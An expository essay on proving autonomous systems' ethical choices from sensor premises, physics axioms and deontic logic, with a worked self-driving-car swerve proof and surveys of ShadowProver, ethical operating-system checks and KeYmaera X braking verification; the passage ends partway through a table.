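# Proving that an autonomous system's ethical choice follows from sensor data, physics axioms and an ethical theory

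## What is proved, and from which premises

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines behave acceptably toward people. Some researchers want an autonomous system to act only when it can prove, in a formal logic, that the action is obligatory or at least permissible. The usual example is a self-driving car with passengers aboard that cannot brake in time to avoid an obstacle but has a free lane next to it. The car's software proves that the car ought to swerve before it does so.

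Three kinds of premises go into that proof. Physics axioms describe how bodies move and what each available action would cause, such as how far a car travels while it brakes. Percept premises describe the present situation, and the system derives them from its sensors: an obstacle in this lane, nothing in the next. Ethical axioms express an ethical theory or principle in formulas, for instance that the car ought to protect its passengers when it can do so without harming anyone else. The general form is:

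Physics axioms + percept premises + ethical axioms ⊢ the system ought to do *a*

The symbol ⊢ means that the conclusion on its right can be proved from the premises on its left. All three kinds of premises are necessary. Without the ethical axioms, the system can predict a collision but cannot derive that it ought to do anything about it. Without the percept premises, it can derive only what follows if an obstacle exists. Without the physics axioms, it cannot derive how turning the wheel would affect the passengers' survival.

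TPTP's *The Deathly Dilemma*, an exercise from a library of test problems for theorem-proving programs, has this structure on a small scale. The user writes axioms for a traffic scenario with passengers, pedestrians and barriers, for calculating who dies if the car goes straight or swerves, and for morality. The user then runs a program called Vampire to try to prove a conjecture about what the car should do. The instructions at that point are to "be surprised", adjust the morality axioms and start again. They are partly a joke, but the advice is sound, because if every step of a proof is valid and the conclusion is unacceptable, at least one premise must be rejected.

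### The logical vocabulary

An *axiom* is a premise accepted without proof. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) gives a toy example with two axioms. The first is that Mary loves Tom. The second is that, for any *x* and *y*, if *x* loves *y*, then *y* loves *x*.

A *formal proof* is a finite chain of steps from premises to a conclusion, in which each step follows by a stated rule of inference. Two steps are enough here. The first substitutes Mary and Tom for *x* and *y*, which gives "if Mary loves Tom, then Tom loves Mary". The second uses *modus ponens*, the rule that "P" and "if P then Q" together imply "Q", to conclude that Tom loves Mary. A computer can check this proof without a definition of "loves", because it only has to compare each line with the rules.

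*Entailment* concerns truth rather than derivation. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. A counter-model is a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so finding one shows that entailment fails. For example, without the axiom that love is mutual, "Mary loves Tom" does not entail "Tom loves Mary", because Mary could love Tom without Tom loving her.

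*Soundness* connects the two notions. A logic is sound if its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Modus ponens is such a rule. A rule that allowed the step from "if the road is icy, the car skids" and "the car skids" to "the road is icy" would not be, since the car may skid because its tires are bald. Soundness does not guarantee that the premises are true. The axiom of mutual love is false of actual people, but a sound logic can still use it to derive "Tom loves Mary".

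A *theorem prover* is a program that searches for a formal proof of a given statement from given premises. Given the two axioms and the statement "Tom loves Mary", it would return the two-step proof. Finding a proof is harder than checking one. Sen, Bringsjord and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Diagrammatic Reasoning in Axiomatic Physics*, distinguish a machine that judges whether a given proof of a theorem from axioms is valid from one that has to produce the proof itself. A car that decides for itself needs to find proofs quickly, while an investigator who examines its log after a crash only needs to check them.

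The last piece is the *deontic operator*, which marks a statement as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. If *p* stands for "the car yields", then O*p* stands for "it ought to be that the car yields". A logic with such operators needs axioms for them. One axiom of standard deontic logic, the simplest system, carries obligation across a conditional. Suppose it ought to be that if the car yields, it slows. If it also ought to be that the car yields, then it ought to be that the car slows. Another axiom rules out conflicting obligations, so it cannot be that the car both ought to yield and ought not to yield.

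As Bringsjord and colleagues note, standard deontic logic contains no agents. "It ought to be that the patient gets her medicine" does not specify whose job that is. They therefore prefer a logic that the philosopher John Horty developed, in which one can write that a particular robot ought to *see to it* that the patient gets her medicine. An agent sees to it that *p* if *p* holds in every future that remains possible given the agent's action. A car that swerves across what may be black ice does not see to it that its passengers are safe, even if they end up unhurt.

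### What follows, what the program does, and what happens

A finished proof supports the claim that this choice follows from these premises. That claim can be true even if the car's program does not always choose as its ethical rule prescribes, or if things turn out badly for the people on the road.

If the car's software mistakes a plastic bag for a child, the proof that the car ought to swerve may be valid and the program may follow its rule exactly, but the car swerves unnecessarily and perhaps injures someone. If a bug makes the program skip its ethical axioms whenever two obstacles appear at once, an earlier proof about a single obstacle is still correct, but the program does not always follow the rule. A car with no ethical axioms may also avoid a pedestrian by luck.

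*Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) distinguishes four statements that can be confused: the car *will* change lanes, it *can* change lanes, it *sees to it that* it changes lanes, and it *ought to* change lanes. No two of these are equivalent. For example, a car that hits a slippery patch will change lanes without seeing to it, and a car that ought to change lanes may fail to.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the last case to explain why obligation needs a logic of its own. In the ordinary logic of necessity, whatever is necessarily true is true. If the same rule held for obligation, whatever is obligatory would be true, and every agent would always do its duty, which is absurd. It would also be impossible to reason sensibly about what an agent should do after violating an obligation, because "*p* is obligatory and *p* is false" would be a contradiction, and anything follows from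 a contradiction.

The three claims also need different evidence. Checking the proof establishes that a choice follows from its premises. Establishing that a program always follows its rule requires considering every input it might receive, which researchers often do by model checking, an automatic exploration of all the states that a model of the system can reach. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, note that a successful check shows only that the system always chooses in line with its code, given the information it has. They also observe that work in machine ethics usually tacitly assumes that the ethical reasoner will receive complex and nuanced information.

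Whether the outcome is good depends on that information, the physics, the brakes and tires, and whether the ethical theory is a good one. Whether the theory is good is not an engineering question. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a position paper on the engineering of machine ethics, accordingly treats choosing a moral theory and implementing it in a machine as separate problems.

### The proposals of 2005 and 2006

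Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed the idea in 2005 in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*. They encoded Horty's logic in a proof system called Athena, so that a machine could check a proof that an action is permissible or obligatory. They also suggested translating such proofs into English to explain a robot's actions to people. Competing work at the same symposium included a project for a utilitarian mobile robot, two papers on Asimov's laws and deontological ethics, and a paper on bottom-up and top-down approaches to modeling human moral faculties (AAAI, 2005).

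The 2006 paper turned the idea into a general method. Robots may perform only actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected. They must also perform every relevant obligatory action, subject to ties and conflicts. Bringsjord and colleagues do not recommend a particular ethical code. A hospital's overseers might even combine codes, using a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a rule of strict duty for mercy killing.

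Once the overseers have settled on a code, engineers write it as a set of formulas and add two more sets. One contains general truths, such as that if one moment is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third. The other contains facts about the robot's workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan. This is close to the schema of physics, percepts and ethics, but the paper does not mention laws of motion, which would belong among the general truths. The facts also differ, because a floor plan stays the same while a moving car's percept premises are out of date within a fraction of a second. The method also has the robot stop and consult people whenever automated reasoning yields no verdict, which is reasonable on a hospital ward but of little use to a car about to crash.

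The paper's worked example has two robots on the night shift in an intensive care unit. One looks after a patient on life support, and could switch it off to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. The other looks after a patient in extreme pain, and could delay an expensive drug to save the hospital money. There are four candidate codes:

| Code | What the robots ought to do |
|---|---|
| J | The first robot ends life support |
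| J* | As in J, and the second robot delays the drug |
| O | The second robot does not delay the drug |
| O* | As in O, and the first robot does not end life support |

Bringsjord and colleagues then check whether they can prove from each code that the best outcome occurs, with life support on and the drug delivered on time. They can prove this from O* but not from the other three codes, and they conclude that the best outcome is obtainable only under O*.

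That conclusion is too strong. Code J does exclude the best outcome if the robots do as they ought, because it requires the first robot to end life support. But code O contains no rule about life support, so the first robot might well leave the machine running, and then the best outcome occurs. The four answers show that O* is the only code of the four that *ensures* the best outcome, which is a good reason to choose it, but they do not show that every other code excludes that outcome.

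The ethical code also does not imply the outcome by itself. From O* it follows that the first robot *ought* to keep the patient on life support, but the outcome concerns what the robot *does*. To derive the outcome, Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots' obligations are of an especially strict kind and that the robots always meet obligations of this kind. They call the second assumption "natural and key". It is key because it supplies the step from "ought" to "does", which deontic logic rightly leaves out. Justifying it would require evidence about the robot's software and hardware, which the ethical code does not provide.

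The paper acknowledges other difficulties. People will sometimes violate their obligations, and standard deontic logic can produce contradictions when used to work out what ought to happen next. Proof search in expressive logics is slow, although the authors guess that an application would need no more than about four million formulas, which they think provers could handle. The method also can't be used where nobody can formulate an ethical code in clear language, and in that case they advise against building robots for life-or-death situations at all.

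### Why proof, and not testing or learning

Bringsjord and colleagues give several reasons for relying on logic. Ethicists already state their theories as sentences and argue from them, and logic has a long record of success in computer science. The most important reason is that proof gives better grounds for trusting a robot than testing does. A robot that does well in every trial can still go wrong in the next case, but if the premises of a proof are true, its conclusion cannot be false.

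The proof still depends on testing, because engineers learn some of its premises from trials, such as the grip of a tire on wet asphalt and the error rate of a pedestrian detector. But the testing now applies to particular premises, which people can read and dispute one at a time, rather than to the robot's behavior as a whole. This advantage explains why Bringsjord and colleagues insist on natural deduction, a style of proof that resembles the way mathematicians argue, rather than the resolution method of many automated provers, whose output is nearly unreadable to anyone but a specialist.

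Other researchers would have machines learn their ethics from human judgments. The best-known are Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who point out in *Robot Be Good* that robots that assist the elderly may face ethical dilemmas even in seemingly everyday situations. According to Dennis and Slavkovik, the Andersons' system GenEth uses machine learning to extract a principle from the input of professional ethicists. It scores each option on features such as harm or loss of privacy, and the learned principle determines which duty matters more in a given case, so the system might accept a loss of privacy for a gain in safety. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that a system built on intuitions has to deal with conflicting intuitions. They would instead derive ethical principles from the conditions that an agent's reasons must satisfy to be coherent.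 GenEth is still compatible with the logicists' approach, because it learns an explicit principle, which one could write down as an ethical axiom and prove things from. A system that learned only to imitate human verdicts, with no principle that anyone could state, would give a theorem prover no ethical premise.

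## A worked proof that the car should swerve

A car that acts on proofs goes through four stages, many times a second. First, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) give ranges and speeds, and cameras help distinguish a parked truck from a shadow. Second, perception software translates the sensor data into formulas such as "there is an obstacle 22 m ahead in this lane". Third, a theorem prover combines these formulas with the stored physics and ethical axioms and searches for a proof that some action is obligatory. Fourth, control software turns the wheel or applies the brakes.

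Only the third stage is logic. If the perception software reports an obstacle that isn't there, the prover can detect the error only if the false formula contradicts another one. And a proof that the car ought to swerve does not make it swerve. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) partly connects proof to action with an explicit rule. If an agent believes that it ought to do something whenever a certain condition holds, and also believes that the condition holds, then it acquires the goal of doing it. A planner can then work toward the goal. Whether the car reaches the goal still depends on its tires, brakes and control software, which the rule does not cover.

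### The physics of the example

The numbers in this example are invented. A car is traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when its sensors detect a stationary obstacle 22 m ahead. The next lane is clear, and the car must move 2 m sideways to miss the obstacle. The brakes or steering take effect 0.1 s after detection. The friction coefficient, the ratio of the tires' maximum grip to the car's weight, is 0.7. The calculation treats the car as a point mass, so it ignores the car's length and how its weight shifts in a turn.

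Grip limits how quickly the car can change its velocity in any direction. The limit *a* is the friction coefficient times the acceleration of gravity, 0.7 × 9.81, or about 6.9 m/s². During the delay the car covers 2 m, which leaves 20 m.

To stop from speed *v*, the car needs *v*²/2*a*, or about 29 m. It travels another 2 m during the delay, so it needs about 31 m in total, but the obstacle is only 22 m away. The car would reach the obstacle at √(*v*² − 2*a* × 20), or about 11 m/s (40 km/h).

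The car takes √(2*w*/*a*) to move a distance *w* sideways. Moving 2 m takes about 0.76 s, during which the car travels 15 m forward. With the delay included, the swerve takes 17 m and the car misses the obstacle.

Swerving is the better choice here because of the car's speed. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to it. The two are equal at 2√(2*aw*), about 10.5 m/s. Below that speed, the car would do better to brake.

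The figure of 17 m does not include the distance the car needs to straighten out. When the car passes the obstacle, it is still sliding sideways at about 5 m/s. Straightening out takes another 0.76 s and another 2 m of sideways movement, and by then the car is about 33 m beyond the point where it detected the obstacle. So "the next lane is clear" has to cover a sideways movement of 4 m and a stretch of road 33 m long. If the car had only 2 m of room in which to move over *and* straighten out, it would need about 24 m of road, and it would hit the obstacle.

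### The derivation

The ethical principle in the example is: if some available action is predicted to harm nobody seriously, take such an action. For short, call an action *harmless* if the car's software predicts that it will harm nobody seriously. The proof then uses these premises:

| Label | Kind | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Percept | The car is moving at 20 m/s |
| P2 | Percept | An obstacle is 22 m ahead, and missing it takes 2 m of sideways movement |
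| P3 | Percept | The rest of the path that a swerve would follow is clear |
| P4 | Percept | The friction coefficient is 0.7 |
| F1 | Physics | The car can keep going, brake fully or swerve, and can do nothing else |
| F2 | Physics | Every action takes effect after 0.1 s, and the car keeps its speed until then |
| F3 | Physics | The formulas above for grip, braking and sideways movement hold |
| F4 | Physics | A car can hit only what is in its path |
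| E1 | Ethics | An action that leads to no collision is harmless, and one that leads to a collision at more than 5 m/s is not |
| E2 | Ethics | If some available action is harmless, the car ought to take a harmless action |

Each step lists the premises and earlier steps that it relies on:

1. When an action takes effect, the obstacle is 20 m away (P1, P2, F2).
2. The car can accelerate in any direction at up to 6.9 m/s² (P4, F3).
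3. If the car keeps going, it hits the obstacle at 20 m/s (1, P1).
4. If the car brakes, it hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s (1, 2, P1, F3).
5. If the car swerves, it has moved 2 m sideways after about 15 m, so it misses the obstacle (1, 2, P1, P2, F3).
6. If the car swerves, it hits nothing else either (P3, F4).
7. Keeping going and braking are not harmless (3, 4, E1).
8. Swerving is harmless (5, 6, E1).
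9. Some available action is harmless (8, F1).
10. The car ought to take a harmless action (9, E2).
11. In every future open to the car, if it takes a harmless action, it swerves (7, 8, F1).
12. The car ought to swerve (10, 11).

The word "ought" first appears in step 10, and it comes from E2. Everything before that is prediction and classification.

E1 combines a factual claim about how badly a crash at 5 m/s injures people with a moral judgment about which injuries count as serious. A more careful system would separate them into two premises, so that a doctor could dispute the first and an ethicist the second.

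The proof needs F1 because E2 requires only that the car take *some* harmless action. The prover must therefore rule out every alternative before it can conclude that the car ought to swerve. If the obstacle were 35 m away, braking would also be harmless, and the same premises would yield only that the car ought to brake or swerve. The system would need another rule to choose between them. If a truck filled the next lane, no action would be harmless and E2 would imply nothing. A wetter road or a shorter range reading could also leave the car with no harmless action.

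The last step relies on the rule that if the car ought to do A, and in every future open to it doing A involves doing B, then it ought to do B. The rule has to cover every open future because, in elementary logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Suppose the car is about to brake and so will not take a harmless action. Then "if the car takes a harmless action, it flies" counts as true, and if the rule used this elementary "if", the prover could derive that the car ought to fly.

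### How a prover finds the steps

The car must act before a person could write out the twelve steps, so a program has to find them. Selmer Bringsjord's laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute has built one called ShadowProver. It works with a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus, whose operators express what an agent believes, intends or ought to do at a given time.

Most good theorem provers handle only first-order logic, which has "all" and "some" but no operators for belief or obligation. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe two ways to use such a prover to reason about belief and obligation. One is to treat "believes" as an ordinary relation, like "is heavier than". This is fast but leads to contradictions, because first-order logic lets one name for a thing replace another anywhere. Suppose the object ahead is a child, but the car believes the object ahead is a plastic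 bag. The prover could then swap the names and conclude that the car believes the child is a plastic bag. The other is to describe, in first-order logic, all the rules of a richer logic that has the missing operators. This is accurate but can be slow.

ShadowProver replaces each formula about beliefs or obligations with a single meaningless symbol, its "shadow", so that the first-order prover cannot alter what is inside. It then calls the first-order prover. If that finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the rules for belief and obligation to the original formulas, adds whatever follows, and calls the first-order prover again. It repeats these steps until it finds a proof or the rules yield nothing new, in which case it returns "fail".

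For the first-order work it uses an existing program called SNARK, which comes with a theory of simple arithmetic. This helps because steps 3 to 5 of the swerve proof are almost entirely arithmetic. Govindarajulu and colleagues list built-in arithmetic and causation among the requirements for any prover that reasons about ethics. They also want the prover to find the most ethical action in a situation, not just confirm that a proposed action is ethical. The TPTP exercise similarly requires the user to set up Vampire for arithmetic and for answering questions, so that it can return "swerve" instead of "yes".

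Under the rules of the 2019 design, beliefs carry forward in time, so an agent can still reason from what it came to believe earlier. This is harmless if the formula includes its own time, as in "the next lane is clear at 14:03:07". If the formula is just "the next lane is clear", the prover could still use it after a motorcycle had moved into the lane.

Govindarajulu and colleagues left for future work a proof that their algorithm is sound and also complete, meaning that it finds a proof whenever one exists. A bug in the search could therefore produce a faulty derivation. Having a separate, much simpler program check each finished proof would catch a wrong step, but it wouldn't find a proof that the search had missed.

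### The case for logicians in the car industry

In 2016, Bringsjord and Atriya Sen argued for using logic in self-driving cars. They observe that an intelligent car has to improvise. Bringsjord once drove an SUV down a steep, icy street in Troy, New York, by steering it into the curb and the snowbank every fifteen feet or so to slow down. A car that can invent such a maneuver will do things its engineers did not specifically anticipate, and it will have the power to do great good or great harm. As in 2006, Bringsjord does not consider testing sufficient, and he and Sen want carmakers to formally verify the car's software and control its behavior through explicit ethical reasoning.

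But improvisation also makes proof harder. F1 gives the car three actions, and using the curb as a brake isn't one of them. To find that maneuver, a prover would need axioms about curbs, snowbanks and tires, and would have to search a huge number of possible maneuvers. The engineers would also have to trust those axioms in the unusual situations where improvisation is useful, which is where they have tested them least.

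Bringsjord and Sen go further and hold that it is imprudent to base such cars on machine learning. The driverless taxis now on the roads nevertheless rely heavily on learned components. That does not refute the argument for an explicit ethical check, because a car can use machine learning to recognize pedestrians and logic to decide how it should treat them.

Bringsjord and Sen's laboratory demonstrations are toy-sized. In one, a self-driving car is about to run over a figure of Bert from *Sesame Street*, and a robot on a table above dives into the car's path and sacrifices itself. They classify this act as supererogatory, meaning good but beyond duty. In the other, a second self-driving car saves Bert by bumping the first one off course. They classify this as an obligation, and it is the kind of behavior they want from carmakers. The bump is a slight crash, and they point out that meeting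 an obligation can involve breaking an ordinary traffic rule. The principle in the swerve example would also allow the bump, because it counts only serious harm.

The demonstrations show that a machine can treat a duty differently from an act of heroism. They provide no evidence about premises such as F3 and P4, because a toy car on a tabletop reveals little about how real tires grip at 20 m/s. They also don't test the moral judgment very hard, since hardly anyone would object to bumping a toy car to save Bert. Bringsjord and Sen have little interest in the harder dilemmas philosophers discuss, which they expect to be exceedingly rare on the road. They worry more that utilitarianism would demand too much of a fleet of powerful cars.

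They also hold that the car should not present its formal proof to the public, because hardly anyone could follow it. People should instead get a clear and valid argument in English or German. Their example is the first accident caused by one of Google's self-driving cars. Even a novice driver could have explained on the spot what had happened, they write, whereas the motor vehicle authorities had to rely on Google's employees to explain it.

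For the swerve, such an argument might read: "The car could not stop within 22 m, and braking would have led to a dangerous crash. The next lane was clear, so the car swerved." That would probably satisfy a passenger, but a crash investigator would need the full proof, because the short version omits the friction coefficient and the 5 m/s threshold, either of which could be wrong. The investigator would also need some assurance that the English version matches the proof. Producing the English is a separate research problem. The publication list of Bringsjord's RAIR Lab includes a 2022 paper by Michael Giancola and Bringsjord titled *Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations of Modal Logic Proofs*.

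The same list includes *Ethical Operating Systems*, a 2018 chapter by Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Bringsjord, Sen, Jean-Claude Paquin and Kevin O'Neill. In *Programming systems*, their introduction to the book that contains it, De Mol and Primiero (2018) write that the chapter connects ethical reasoning with proof-based verification of the operating system and includes an implementation meant to show that the idea is feasible in a self-driving system. This places the ethical proof at a much lower level of the car's software than the planner that decides when to change lanes.

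### Ethical checks in the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, propose that every robot should have an "ethical substrate" in its operating system, the software that runs all its other programs and controls their access to its hardware. The substrate would sit between the sensors and motors on one side and all the planning software on the other, so every plan would have to pass through it to reach the motors. Ideally, it would also examine every new or updated program before the robot could use it.

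An ethical module that sits on top of the operating system is easy to remove. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine terrorists who steal a military robot and delete its ethical software. In Bringsjord and Sen's version, a police department wants to use a car for chases, so it removes the module that prevents reckless lane changes at high speed. The car then calculates that weaving through traffic at enormous speed would produce some very good result, and it does so. If the prohibition had been part of the operating system, the system would not have run the plan.

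I find the second reason more persuasive in outline than the first, but it needs an example to make it clear.

Two programs that are harmless alone can cause trouble together. In one example, a hospital robot with an information-gathering module acquires an empathy module, which obliges it to take care of a patient's needs. The information module contains the facts that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. The robot's general knowledge includes the facts that giving money requires having it, that the only ways to get it are selling drugs and some legal activity, and that selling drugs is illegal. Its designers have forbidden illegal acts.

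Engineers who check each module separately find no contradiction, because the obligation, the facts about money and the prohibition are in different modules. When Govindarajulu and Bringsjord put all the formulas together, SNARK proved a contradiction, because taking care of the patient leads to selling drugs, which is forbidden. The operating system could then reject the new module or look for the smallest change to the formulas that removes the contradiction.

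The encoding lists "the robot takes care of the patient's needs" as both a fact and an obligation, so it again assumes that the robot does what it ought to do. This is a weakness, but the assumption is reasonable for a safety check, since the engineers want to know what would happen if the robot obeyed the new module.

A similar check would be useful in the swerving car. If a supplier added a module that always forbids leaving the lane, the prohibition would contradict the premises of the swerve proof. The check could find this contradiction in the workshop, before the car is 22 m from an obstacle. However, it can find only conflicts that follow from the formulas. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow modules to work in any way, even by neural networks, as long as each comes with a description of what it does and which actions it requires or forbids. If a neural network's description is wrong,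 proving the descriptions consistent does not show that the network's behavior is consistent with the other modules.

Moving the check into the operating system also does not stop a thief who replaces the operating system. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, address this objection for guns that lock themselves when firing would be unethical. They propose building the ethics into hardware that nobody can alter, though they grant that the problem needs a longer discussion. One difficulty is that unalterable hardware would also preserve any mistake in the ethical axioms.

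The system the laboratory was building in 2015 did not yet meet the proposed requirement. Its robot consulted the ethical software only when it classified a situation as ethically charged, so an unrecognized problem would bypass the check. The design does try quick methods first, as a car would need to. A fast, shallow layer examines the situation and passes difficult cases to the next layer, which looks for a similar past case. The system turns to slow proofs in more expressive logics only if that search fails.

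### When the proof does not arrive in time

The car in the example would reach the obstacle 1.1 s after detecting it. The swerve takes 15 m, so it has to take effect while the obstacle is at least that far away, within about 0.34 s of detection. Sensing, translation, proof search and the steering response all have to fit into that time.

At least one published proof took much longer. In the gun study, Bringsjord and colleagues ran two simulations on an Apple laptop without special optimization. ShadowProver took less than a second to prove that a would-be murderer's gun must lock, and three seconds to prove that a police officer's gun must not. The first proof might have been fast enough for the car, but the second took about nine times as long as the car had. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 60 m in three seconds. However, these proofs solved different problems and ran on a laptop, so they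 are weak evidence of how long the swerve proof would take.

Other emergencies leave more time. In *Adjudication of Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI*, Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues (2020) discuss a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car was traveling at 44 mph, almost the same speed as in the example, and its radar first detected the pedestrian about 5.6 s, or roughly 110 m, before the collision. Even after a three-second proof search, the car would have had about 50 m left, and on a road with the example's friction it could have stopped in less than 30 m. Giancola and colleagues believe that automated logical reasoning could have prevented the death. There was enough time for a proof, provided that the car had correct percept premises early enough.

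Faster computers help but do not remove the problem entirely, because first-order theoremhood is undecidable, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936. No program can take any set of premises and any statement and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether the statement follows. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. When a car's prover has run for 0.3 s without finding a proof, there is therefore no general way to tell whether it is about to find one or none exists. The sketch of ShadowProver's algorithm assumes a first-order prover that returns "fail" whenever there is no proof. A real prover has to stop at some point, and it may return "fail" only because it ran out of time.

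The swerve proof only has to compare three actions using arithmetic with real numbers, so it does not need the full power of first-order logic. Alfred Tarski proved that a program can determine whether any first-order statement about the addition, multiplication and order of real numbers is true. But the time required can grow extremely fast as the number of variables increases, so the program may not finish before the car has to act.

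A better solution is to do most of the work before the trip. Engineers can prove a general theorem for any speed *v*, distance *d*, delay *t*, sideways movement *w* and grip limit *a*. Given F1, the ethical axioms and a clear path, the car ought to swerve if two conditions hold:

- *d* > *vt* + *v*√(2*w*/*a*), so that a swerve misses the obstacle
- *v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*) > 25, so that braking would still end in a collision at more than 5 m/s

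On the road, the car only has to insert its measurements. In the example, 22 is greater than 17 and 125 is greater than 25, and a computer can check both almost instantly. But engineers must foresee the type of situation, so this method does not allow the improvisation that Bringsjord and Sen wanted.

For everything else, the system needs a fallback. The 2006 method had the robot consult people, but there is no time for that here. In the gun simulations, once the prover has shown that firing is wrong, the gun stays locked unless the prover can also show that an exception applies. This works because a locked gun is usually safe, but a moving car has no equivalent default. If the car may perform only actions it has proved permissible, and the prover has found no proof, then it may not brake, swerve or keep going, yet it will inevitably do one of the three.

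The obvious fallback is to brake, and it works better if the car starts early. If no proof arrives, a car that brakes as soon as it can hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s, compared with about 14 m/s if it first waits for the prover until the last moment for a swerve, 0.34 s after detection. Braking early also gives the prover more time. Because the car is slowing down, a swerve that takes effect up to about 0.45 s after detection still misses the obstacle, as long as the car releases the brakes and uses all its grip for steering. The prover would have to reason about the speed and position the car will have when the swerve takes effect, since P1 stops being true as soon as the brakes engage.

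Braking early is better in this example, but it could be the worse choice if a truck were close behind. The engineers therefore also have to justify the fallback, with its own premises about physics, perception and ethics, before the car leaves the factory.

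## Which physics the proof assumes

The physics premises of the swerve proof, F1 to F4, cover one car, one stationary obstacle and three maneuvers. A more general theory would cover more situations, but a prover would need more steps to derive a conclusion about this car on this road. Logicians have axiomatized physics at several levels of generality, and the most general theories are of little use for deciding what a car should do.

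### Relativity as a set of axioms

Sen and colleagues present a formal proof in special relativity that Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor constructed. The theorem is that no observer observes the same event at two different space-time locations, where a location is a place together with a time. The proof has three main premises:

- A body belongs to the event that an observer sees at a location exactly when the observer sees the body pass through that location.
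- For an unaccelerated observer, some photon passes through two locations exactly when getting from one to the other requires the speed of light.
- For any two different locations *p* and *q*, there is a third location *z* that light can reach from *p* but that is not at light speed from *q*.

For any two different locations *p* and *q* and the corresponding *z*, some photon passes through both *p* and *z*. If it also passed through *q*, then *z* and *q* would be at light speed from each other, which they are not. The photon therefore belongs to the event at *p* but not to the event at *q*, so the two events are different.

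That argument takes a few sentences in English, but the version built by hand in the proof assistant Slate has about seventy numbered lines. In a shorter version, two intermediate statements connect the premises to the theorem, and the prover SNARK fills in the remaining steps. Sen's 2017 dissertation, *Computational axiomatic science*, extended the approach to verifying and discovering proofs in chemistry and biology as well as physics.

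This work shows that a computer can check a physics argument all the way down to its premises. Slate also lists the axioms that each line depends on, which would be very useful to a crash investigator. But the premises above don't include forces, tires or friction, so nothing about stopping a car follows from them. Relativity's extra accuracy is also unnecessary for a car. At 20 m/s, relativity would change the car's 29 m braking distance by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom, while lowering the friction coefficient from 0.7 to 0.6 adds about 5 m.

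### A logic for braking

A car's computer makes decisions at separate moments, while the car moves continuously between them. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that mix the two. Its formulas contain small programs that combine ordinary instructions with differential equations. If α is such a program, [α]*P* means that *P* is true after every possible run of α.

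A simple braking model needs only a few symbols. Let *d* be the distance to a stationary obstacle, *v* the car's speed, *b* its braking deceleration, *A* its maximum acceleration and *ε* the longest time between two decisions. The program repeats two steps any number of times:

1. **Control.** The car brakes at *b*. If it passes a safety test, it may accelerate at *A* instead.
2. **Motion.** For at most *ε* seconds, *d* shrinks at the rate *v*, and *v* changes at the chosen rate without going below zero.

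The safety claim is then

*d* > *v*²/2*b* → [(control; motion)\*] *d* > 0

In words, if the car starts with enough room to brake, it never reaches the obstacle, however many times it repeats the two steps. The claim is true only if the safety test is strict enough. A sufficient test is

*d* > *v*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*)

The first term on the right is the braking distance from the current speed. The second is the distance the car travels before its next decision, plus the extra braking distance for the speed it gains in that time.

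The proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that no repetition can make false. Here it is *d* > *v*²/2*b*. While the car brakes, *d* and the braking distance *v*²/2*b* both shrink at *v* meters per second, so the gap between them stays the same. If the car accelerates instead, the test has ensured that there will still be room to brake at the next decision. The invariant therefore holds after every repetition, and since it implies that *d* is greater than zero, *d* stays greater than zero on a trip of any length.

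With the swerving car's figures and an invented maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the test requires the obstacle to be at least about 32 m away. The obstacle in the example is 22 m away, which is less than the braking distance alone. The starting condition is false, so the theorem does not apply.

Verified braking keeps a car out of the kind of emergency that the swerve proof is meant to handle. If its sensors could detect obstacles only 22 m ahead, a car would have to drive at no more than about 17 m/s to always have room to stop. The emergency would then arise only if something violated the model, such as a crate falling off a truck.

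Platzer's group has built KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for the logic. The code that must be correct for its proofs to be sound is under 2,000 lines long, and researchers have verified the soundness of the logic's proof rules in two other proof systems. This is better evidence of soundness than Govindarajulu and colleagues could offer for ShadowProver in 2019. But KeYmaera X normally relies on outside programs for arithmetic, and a bug in one could still produce a false theorem.

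Arithmetic also limits how fast a proof can run, because the proof rules reduce a claim about motion to a claim about real numbers, which can be slow to decide. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car that follows certain rules on a single-lane highway never hits the car ahead. The main proof took about 15 seconds, more than forty times as long as the swerving car has. But the theorem holds for all permitted values of speed, braking power and reaction time, so the engineers have to prove it only once.

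### Obstacles that move

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, extended this kind of proof to robots that steer along curves among moving obstacles. They had to decide what safety means when an obstacle can drive into a robot that is standing still. They proved four versions:

| Version | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles |
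|---|---|---|
| Static | It never hits anything | They do not move |
| Passive | It never collides while it is moving | They have a known top speed |
| Passive friendly | It also stops where obstacles still have room to avoid it | They also have a known reaction time and minimum braking power |
| Passive orientation | It never collides while moving, except with an obstacle from outside its field of view | They have a known top speed |

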